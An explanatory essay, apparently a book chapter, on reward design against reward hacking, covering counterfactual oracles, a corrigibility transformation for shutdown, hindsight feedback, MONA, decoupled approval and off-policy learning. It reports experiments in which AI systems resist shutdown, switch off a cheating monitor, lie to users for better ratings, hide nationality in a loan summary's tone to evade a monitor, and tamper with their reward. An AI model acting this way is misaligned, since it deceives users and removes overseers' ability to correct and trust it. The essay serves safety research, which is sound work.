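Suppose an oracle forecasts a bank's share price. If the forecast doesn't affect the price, it will be 40 or 60 with equal probability. A forecast of 50 would not affect the price, but a forecast of 0 would start a panic and drive the price to 0. An ordinary rule sets the oracle's reward to minus the squared error of its forecast.

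| Forecast | Average score if people read it | Average score if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −100 | −100 |
| 0 | 0 | −2,600 |

If people always read the forecast, the oracle gets the most reward by ruining the bank, because the rule rewards accuracy and a collapse is easy to predict.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. On a small, randomly chosen share of occasions, a device hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the result and scores the answer. On all other occasions the oracle earns 0 and its episode ends, and only then do people see what it wrote. With $E$ for an erasure, $F$ for the quantity to forecast, $o$ for the answer and $S$ for the scoring formula, the expected reward is

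$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o) \mid E]$$

This is the formula for effective disbelief again, where $Z$ is the event that someone reads the answer and the constant reward is 0. If the device erases 1% of answers, a forecast of 50 has an expected reward of −1 and a forecast of 0 has an expected reward of −26. The panic no longer helps the oracle, because it would happen only if someone read the answer, and the reward would then be 0.

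The scoring formula must be a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, so that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the average it expects. Its best answer is then $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the average result if nobody reads the forecast.

### What the oracle's answers leave out

The oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so it can be wrong for the people who do. Armstrong and O'Rourke show this with a simulation of 26 fictional companies. If the oracle's forecast becomes public, a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$ after a forecast of 6. They trained a small neural network only on the erased episodes, in which nobody read the forecasts. Its error fell to zero in those episodes, but not when people read the forecasts.

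An ordinary accuracy score would favour a forecast of 10.5, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. That forecast would come true partly because the oracle made it. Which answer is more useful depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to prevent them. A warning about what will happen if nobody reads it can be useful even though it turns out to be wrong.

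The oracle also learns slowly. If 1% of its answers are erased, it takes 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers, and people never see those 500. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a design in which erasures happen only in the oracle's planning model. People could then read every answer, but the answers would depend on how well the model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

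People must also be able to score an erased answer properly. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even though they never see the forecast. If they ask another oracle after an erasure, the original oracle may forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

Finally, the oracle must not be able to influence the erasure. With squared error, an erased answer never scores above 0, while an answer that people read scores 0, so an oracle that could disable the device would gain by disabling it. The oracle must also be unable to tell in advance that people will read a particular answer, because it would then score 0 whatever it wrote and have no reason to be accurate.

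Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting the oracle to a short list of answers that are almost certainly safe. People can then read every answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what actually happens. But the oracle still has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. If asked which share will rise most, it could pick the one that investors would buy on its recommendation.

### The reward for refusing, paid for accepting

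The shutdown button needs a rule that works when the system can influence the event. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs one by giving the system a free way to say no. An update here means a change of goal or a shutdown that people request through a designated channel. The construction has three steps:

1. With every action, the system also chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Refusing costs nothing.
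2. The system predicts the return it would get under its original goal if it took the action and refused.
3. It receives this predicted return immediately, whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. Its discount factor is 0, so later rewards don't count.

As a formula,

$$R_C(s, a, \text{refuse}) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}), \qquad R_C(s, a, \text{accept}) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta$$

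where $Q$ is the expected return under the original goal.

Suppose an agent earns 32 for reaching a target, with a discount factor of 0.95. The direct route takes 10 moves and crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. Pressing a button on the way disables the tile, but the trip then takes 14 moves. The agent earns a bonus of 8 for accepting a shutdown request.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Transformed reward |
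|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 2.0 | 28.2 |
| Disable the tile and refuse shutdown | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Disable the tile and accept shutdown | 16.4 | 24.4 |

Under the original reward, the agent goes directly and refuses. It has no reason to take the detour, because refusing carries no penalty. The transformed reward also removes the agent's reason to refuse. The agent earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

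The rule also handles the coin and the arm. If the system builds the arm and refuses the shutdown it causes, it still gets 0 after tails, so the predicted return stays at 5. The payment arrives after the system chooses an action but before it carries the action out, so the action's effects cannot change the payment.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. He assumes that the original goal's survival has no value under that goal, and that the same action has the same results whichever goal the system has. Preventing updates would still be as good as not interfering if it could be done without any loss under the transformed goal, so Hudson advises designing the update channels so that disrupting them causes at least a slight loss.

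The basic construction does not ensure that machinery the system builds will obey the button. Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that lack this property, large enough to outweigh any gain. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson trained agents in a grid with two tiles that could shut them down. One was a designated channel and the other was not, and separate buttons disabled them. The intended behaviour was to disable only the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the other. With both tiles active at the start, 64 training runs of each method gave these results:

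| Training method | Accepted a designated shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% | 11% |
| Standard reward | 6% | 11% | 88% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% | 86% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 63% | 48% |

The designated tile triggered a shutdown request only 90% of the time, so 89% is close to the maximum. When agents could not refuse, they often disabled the tile instead, as the theory predicts. The result for the extra reward is less informative, because those agents had evidently not learned the best policy. Shutting down earned four times as much as reaching the target, so the best policy was to accept every time. All the agents had first practised refusing.

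In another grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted an update in 95% to 98% of test episodes, depending on how much fruit there was, while agents with a standard reward accepted one in about 5%. Those that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the fruit that triggered them and collected fewer ripe fruits.

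Hudson also tested the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models worked on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor checked for cheating. Given the option, they switched off the monitor 73% of the time under the ordinary goal and 1% under the transformed one. But the transformed goal included an instruction not to switch it off, so they may only have been following that instruction. They cheated about as often under both goals, since the transformation makes a system easier to correct without improving its original goal.

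### Objections to the transformation

A commenter on Hudson's essay *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* objected that the system has to learn what it would earn by refusing updates, which means training it for many steps before it is corrigible. That seems feasible only in a simulator. Hudson replied that a pretrained model could already predict much of this, and that the dangers of training outside a simulator are not specific to the method.

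The reader also doubted that trained models pursue their reward at all. Hudson agreed that current models probably don't, but argued that a model without goals has less reason to resist updates and that the transformed reward consistently reinforces accepting them.

A harder problem is that the system still has a reason to block channels that the designer has not designated. The essay acknowledges this, and the first grid experiment counted such blocking as correct behaviour. These channels also threaten the assumption that the system loses nothing by refusing a request. Suppose the operators of the pump system would respond to a refusal by cutting the power. If there is a 20% chance that they request a shutdown, the predicted return from refusing is 80 instead of 100. Cutting the button's wire uses up 5 units of reward but prevents the request, which raises the prediction to 95. The transformed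 reward then favours cutting the wire, even though the system would have accepted the request. The essay suggests that the problem is smaller if the system expects people to use the designated channels first. In this example they do, but their response to a refusal still gives the system a reason to cut the wire.

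## Paying on a judge's forecast of the result

In 2017, a team that included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano trained a robot hand to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal, and the system learned its reward from these choices. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the person saw the scene from only one angle. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

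The person judging the hand was assessing something that had already happened, but someone who rates advice often has to predict its results. If a chatbot recommends a television, the value of the advice depends on how the purchase turns out, but users usually rate the conversation as soon as it ends. Their rating therefore depends on a forecast, which is based partly on what the chatbot told them. A rating is called foresight feedback if the judge gives it before seeing the consequences, and hindsight feedback if the judge gives it after seeing them or a simulation of them.

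### Two ways to value advice

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference in two formulas. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the expected benefit to the user of whatever they do next. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

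Here $b$ is the user's belief about the world and $P$ is the belief of a simulator. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the user buys. In the foresight formula, it also affects how good the purchase is assumed to be.

Their main test uses a shopping adviser. A user who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product that fails their requirement gets −1. A user who buys a suitable product gets a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the user pays $1,250, the utility is 0.8.

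Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, the user buys nothing and gets a utility of 0. If the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest set has 8K, a user who is 90% sure the claim is true may buy it. The foresight value is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, but the true utility is −1. The lie would therefore be rated above the truth immediately, but below it in hindsight.

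### Satisfied customers with the wrong product

To test this, Liang and colleagues built simulated shops with ten product categories. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the user had to ask about the features. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and a separate test set of 1,200 examples.

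They trained the chatbots in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a reward model that had learned from the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot from the comparisons without a separate reward model. With hindsight feedback, the judge saw limited information about the outcome before choosing. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

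| Training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while utility fell. A chatbot that never persuaded anyone to buy would have scored 0 on utility. Since a purchase can't score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that did not meet their requirement.

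The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, asked a chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. After rating the chatbot, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
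|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. The participants were not spending their own money on things they needed, and the chatbots had learned from a simulated judge. The study therefore shows that chatbots trained this way can mislead people, but not that training on feedback from people would produce such chatbots.

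A more accurate model of the immediate ratings would not solve this problem, because the misleading answer gets higher ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to people's preferences rather than to errors in modelling them. Its analysis assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation.

### When an inaccurate simulation is good enough

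Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can help even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, provided the simulator's errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the user. A designer can arrange this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. When they used the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator, PPO still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator.

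Errors that don't depend on what the chatbot says can still reward lying if they are common enough. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports that the television has 8K in 20% of cases, and honesty has an expected value of 0. A lie that leads to a purchase then has an expected value of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$, so honesty is better. If the simulator is wrong in 60% of cases, the lie's expected value rises to $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so lying is better. The chatbot can't make the simulator less accurate, but it can still learn to recommend products that the simulator overrates.

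The premise is easy to satisfy in a shop, because a television's resolution doesn't depend on the conversation, but harder when the answer itself is being evaluated. To predict how well a business plan would work, the simulator has to read the plan, and a plan that misleads a person might mislead the simulator too. Even in the shopping experiment, the judge considers the conversation along with the outcome, so flattery could still raise the rating.

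The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after $N$ steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards possible at one step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.05 after 50. Advice that causes harm years later would need a long simulation, and the authors expect complicated chains of consequences to need more elaborate methods than theirs.

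Hindsight can also miss the harm from inaction. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If training worked the same way, a chatbot that talked users out of a good purchase would leave no bad outcome for the judge to see.

### Approving each step before its outcome

Hindsight feedback assumes that a judge who sees the outcome can tell whether it is good. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry about systems that learn to produce outcomes that only look good. They are especially concerned with multi-step reward hacking, where the exploit needs at least two steps. Early steps can weaken the checks on later ones, and a long plan may be too unfamiliar for anyone to evaluate.

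Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), has an overseer rate each step by how useful it is likely to be. The system then learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count towards the current action, as if the discount factor were 0. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to help. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened after the step.

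In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they were thorough. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for passing them.

Suppose the model's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and both sets are correct. The rewards that count towards writing the tests are then:

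| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA removes this incentive. In the experiment, ordinary training led to simple tests and code that did poorly on a separate set of better tests. MONA earned less measured reward but produced better code. Both methods used the same rewards, and the model tried the exploit during training under both. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer, and they think this affected what it explored.

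### Nationality hidden in the tone

In a second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

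With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally, but described the same finances more critically when the researchers changed only the nationality to English. The monitor almost never flagged this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the model's decisions became much less accurate, which confirmed that it was using nationality. With MONA, the swap made no difference, and the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

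The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid gets a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in both. Agents that optimised over enough steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed to optimise further ahead to do the task well. Even when the approval was very noisy, some planning horizon still gave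 good results without the exploit.

### What foresight costs

MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A sycophantic reply also takes one step, as does a false claim about a television that the overseer can't check. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the system has no incentive to influence later states and rewards, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer think the current action will turn out well. They also caution that a system could stumble on a multi-step exploit, or pursue one because of motives it acquired elsewhere.

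MONA can also prevent useful discoveries. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer who saw no point in the move would not have approved it. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the approval perfectly predicts future reward under that policy. If the approval instead predicts the reward that an expert would go on to earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. How much better it does depends on how well the overseer can recognise a good step. The researchers think current systems probably don't need MONA and propose it for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

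### How outcomes can return through the approval

An overseer could try to improve the approval by simulating what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model and basing the approval on the copy's decision. The exploit returned, as the system learned to put nationality into the tone of the summary and the fixed copy responded to that tone. The two models did not have to plan ahead together, because the simulated outcome rewarded the first step directly.

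The researchers therefore rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who predicts whether a step would help the overseer finish the task. A less restrictive option is for the overseer to predict whether the step would help the system. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality might raise their forecast without telling anyone why. Simulated outcomes give weaker protection, and approval based on the full real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

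In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test this ordering on the grid with the camera. Heath did not repeat the full training but took results for a neural network from the original team's released data. Under ordinary training, exploits occurred in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Under MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

He then replaced the exact approval with two learned classifiers, one predicting the probability of the intended behaviour and the other the probability of the exploit. The reward was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never used the exploit, but it did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original work. The agent had barely learned the task and may not have had time to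 learn the exploit either, so the absence of exploits is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Training the second classifier also requires examples of the exploit, while MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise one.

### Choosing between the forecast and the outcome

Liang and colleagues distrust the judge's forecast because the system's answer can distort it, while Farquhar and colleagues distrust training on outcomes because a system can make a bad outcome look good. Both concerns apply to the water pump. A hasty repair may look sound on the day and leak a week later, and a judge would notice only with hindsight. But if the system buys a magnet on Monday and holds it to the gauge on Tuesday, the reading looks excellent in hindsight, whereas a judge who had to approve the purchase in advance would see no use for a magnet.

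| Question | Hindsight feedback | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| What does the judge see? | The answer and a simulated outcome | The step and the situation, but not its outcome |
| When is it reliable? | The outcome is easy to check and the answer can't distort the simulation | The judge can recognise a useful step in advance |
| Where would it fail? | A loan summary that hides nationality in its tone | A false claim about a product that the judge can't check |

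The experiments are compatible because each uses a task that exposes the weakness of the other approach. In the shopping task, the adviser has facts that the judge lacks, and a simple check reveals whether the purchase was suitable. In the loan task, the overseer can see the whole summary, but the measure of success rewards something the designer has forbidden.

Farquhar and colleagues respond to the hindsight proposal by arguing that, for future systems more capable than people, it will be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step exploits in other ways, such as giving judges better tools. In the shop, this could mean showing the judge the product table, which would expose the false claim before anyone bought anything. This works only if someone has the relevant facts in advance. If nobody knows whether a repair will last, even a judge with better tools has to guess, and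 the choice between foresight and hindsight feedback depends on whether a bad guess or a manipulated outcome is the greater danger.

### Rating an action that the system did not take

Both approaches assume that the judge's rating reaches the system intact. If an action can change the rating before it arrives, the system can learn to take that action even when the judge disapproves of it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, weaken the incentive to tamper by separating the action the system takes from the action the judge rates.

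At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks the judge about the second, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

where $\tilde d$ is the rating that arrives. Suppose tampering adds the same amount to whatever rating the judge gives. Because the system chose $k$ independently, this addition has no average effect on the update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline has none in REINFORCE.

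Suppose the judge rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the system receives. The system currently chooses each option half the time.

| Average rating that arrives | For honest work | For tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| The judge rates a separate draw | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With a separate draw, tampering raises both ratings equally, so honest work keeps its advantage of 1. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle relies on a similar separation, since it is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

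Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored rating was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
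| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate draw | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval methods in the table ignored later rewards, as MONA does. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to this, since the agents had no reason to look for the blocks and tampered only when they came across them. The separate draw then reduced tampering to the same rate as for the agent with secure rewards. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that wasn't in its training data. But when the researchers used it as a penalty in training a new agent, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

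The proof fails for actions that raise only their own rating. Suppose an action persuades the judge to add 10 to the rating of that action and no other. If the system chooses it half the time, its average rating is 5, compared with 1 for honest work, so training reinforces it. If the system chooses it less than 10% of the time, its average rating is below 1 and training discourages it. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee might therefore hold while such actions remain rare, but leave the proof to later work.

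A separate draw also makes the judge rely more on foresight, because the system usually doesn't carry out the action under review and the judge has to predict the result. In these experiments, a network that had already learned from the true rewards supplied the approval, so the results show how well decoupling works with an accurate judge. They don't show how accurately people could rate actions they never see.

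## Paying on estimated results of actions never taken

Many systems go further than decoupled approval and learn entirely from untried actions, which a formula or simulator scores instead of a judge. One reason is that live trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Bareinboim and colleagues mention a physician who must work out how several drugs act together without unethical experiments on patients. Another reason is that search engines and advertisers already have huge records of past decisions.

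A record shows only the result of the action taken. To train a new policy on it, a designer has to estimate the results of other actions and use those estimates as the reward. The policy can then increase its reward by choosing actions that get better results or actions whose estimates are too high.

### Reweighting old records

Suppose a website showed advert A to 90% of its visitors and advert B to the other 10%, at random. The owner wants to estimate how many clicks per visit a policy that always shows B would have received. Of 1,000 recorded visits, 100 used B, and 8 of those visitors clicked. Inverse propensity scoring counts each visit with B ten times, because the old policy showed B only one time in ten. It gives visits with A zero weight, because the new policy never shows A. The estimate is $8 \times 10/1000 = 0.08$ clicks per visit.

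In general, let $x_i$ be the situation in the $i$-th record, $a_i$ the action that the old policy took, $r_i$ the reward and $p_i$ the propensity, which is the probability that the old policy gave to that action. The estimated value of a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_i}$$

If the old policy gave every action some chance, this estimate is correct on average, because the old probabilities cancel:

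$$\sum_a p(a)\, r(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)} = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

A single estimate can still be far off. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) points out that the estimate's variance has no upper limit. If the old policy took an action one time in 1,000, one record of that action can have a weight of 1,000. Designers often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

### Credit for matching the log

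Suppose a log contains four different cases. In each, the old policy chose between two equally likely actions, so every propensity is one half. Every action's true reward is 1, so every policy's true value is also 1. A new policy gets a weight of 2 in each case where it takes the logged action and 0 where it takes the other.

| New policy | Weights | Estimate if every action earns 1 | Estimate if every action earns −1 |
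|---|---|---|---|
| Copies all four logged actions | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Copies two of them | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Avoids all four | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every action earns 1, the estimated reward for the policy that copies the logged actions is 2, which no policy can earn. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, every action earns −1, and the policy that avoids every logged action gets the highest estimate, 0, which is also impossible.

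The proof that the estimate is correct on average still holds. The 16 ways to choose one action in each case have estimates that average 1. The estimate is reliable for a policy fixed before the log was collected. But training searches for the policy with the highest estimate, which here is the one whose choices happen to match the old policy's coin tosses.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) named this failure propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. The error grows with the number of actions. In their main example, written here with rewards instead of losses, the logged action in each case was chosen uniformly at random from $k$ actions. The right action earns 2 and the others earn 1. If no case occurs twice, the policy that copies the log has an estimated reward of at least $k$. With 1,000 actions, that estimate is at least 1,000, while the best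 possible policy earns 2.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless for the improvement rules, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. Here the formula multiplies the constant by the policy's average weight, which is 2 for the copying policy and 0 for the avoiding one, so the constant changes which policy looks best. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) notes that Swaminathan and Joachims illustrated the problem without formally defining it, and offers a more general measure of the gap between learning from such logs and learning from fully labelled data.

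### Dividing by the weights

The average weight should be close to 1, so a value far from 1 is a warning sign. The self-normalised estimator uses this fact by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This gives $8/8 = 1$ for the policy that copies all four actions and $4/4 = 1$ for the one that copies two. If every reward is −1 instead, both estimates are −1. The estimate is now a weighted average of rewards in the log, so it stays within their range, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the estimate. It has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

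For the policy that avoids all four actions, the formula gives $0/0$, which is undefined. This is appropriate because the log contains no evidence about the policy, but a program still has to handle the result. If the program treats $0/0$ as 0 and every action earns −1, the avoiding policy again gets the highest estimate.

Swaminathan and Joachims tested both estimators on four collections of items that people had already labelled. An old policy guessed the labels, and the learner saw only how many of those guesses were wrong. In one collection, each item had 22 possible labels, and the old policy got 3.442 of them wrong on average. The researchers trained new policies after shifting the rewards to be all positive or all negative.

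| Estimator | Rewards | Average weight | Wrong labels per test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity | All positive | 2.802 | 2.152 |
| Inverse propensity | All negative | 0.000 | 17.305 |
| Self-normalised | All positive | 0.938 | 2.072 |
| Self-normalised | All negative | 0.941 | 2.079 |

When rewards were negative, the policy trained with the ordinary estimator learned to avoid nearly every action in the log and did worse than random guessing. The sign of the rewards made almost no difference with the self-normalised estimator.

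The self-normalised estimator can still overrate a policy because of lucky logged rewards. If the logged rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1, a policy that copies only the first action gets an estimate of 3. All the results in the table also used a penalty on the estimate's variance. Without that penalty, the self-normalised method got 3.609 labels wrong, slightly more than the old policy it was supposed to improve.

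A new policy can also raise its estimate by shrinking the denominator, the sum of the weights. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a setting in which the policy can do this by choosing actions outside the range that the old one used, even though the log contains nothing to support the higher estimate. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) argues for correcting the estimate by addition instead of division. In the four-case log, a simple version subtracts an assumed reward of 1 before weighting and adds it back afterwards. Every policy then gets an estimate of 1, including the one that avoids the logged actions, whose estimate comes entirely from the assumption.

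### Monsters that never fired

Reweighting becomes impractical when an episode has many steps, because the weights multiply. With two equally likely actions at each step, a fixed 20-step plan matches about one recorded episode in a million. A common alternative is to train a network, called a world model, on the records to predict what happens next, then train the policy inside that simulation. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) report in *On Training in Imagination* that state-of-the-art methods of this kind update the policy without any interaction with the real environment.

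In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way for a task in the shooting game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulation.

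In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the network's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

The simulator produced a probability distribution for the next frame, so the researchers could adjust a setting called temperature to make its predictions more or less random. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game.

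| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator almost always chose the most likely next event, which was that no monster fired. The agents survived whatever they did, so their high simulated scores did not come from finding an exploit.

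More randomness brought the fireballs back. It also made exploits less reliable, because a trick that depends on one exact response from the simulator fails when the response varies. An agent that survived this harder, noisier version could cope with the real game. With too much randomness, though, the simulation becomes too hard to learn from. The best temperature is uncertain because scores varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 at the temperature that scored best. Simulated scores could not have identified the best temperature, since they were highest at the setting with the worst real result.

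### How far ahead a simulator is reliable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hacking to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the reverse of their real order. The paper proves that, when the set of policies includes all small variations on some policy, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their real order or all policies have equal value, either in the simulator or in reality. Proxy rewards have an exception for finite sets of policies, but it does not carry over to simulators.

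The paper therefore looks for simulators whose mistakes are small. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, meaning that the simulator never prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ when reality prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\delta$ be the simulator's largest error in the probability of any next event, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Then the tolerance holds as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead count, is at most

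$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For example, if $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is $(2 + 20)/2 = 11$ steps. Making the simulator a hundred times as accurate, with $\delta = 0.0001$, extends the horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as far. The error $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the records never covered, so a simulator can have a low average error on its training data and still have a very short safe horizon.

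### Lowering the reward where data are thin

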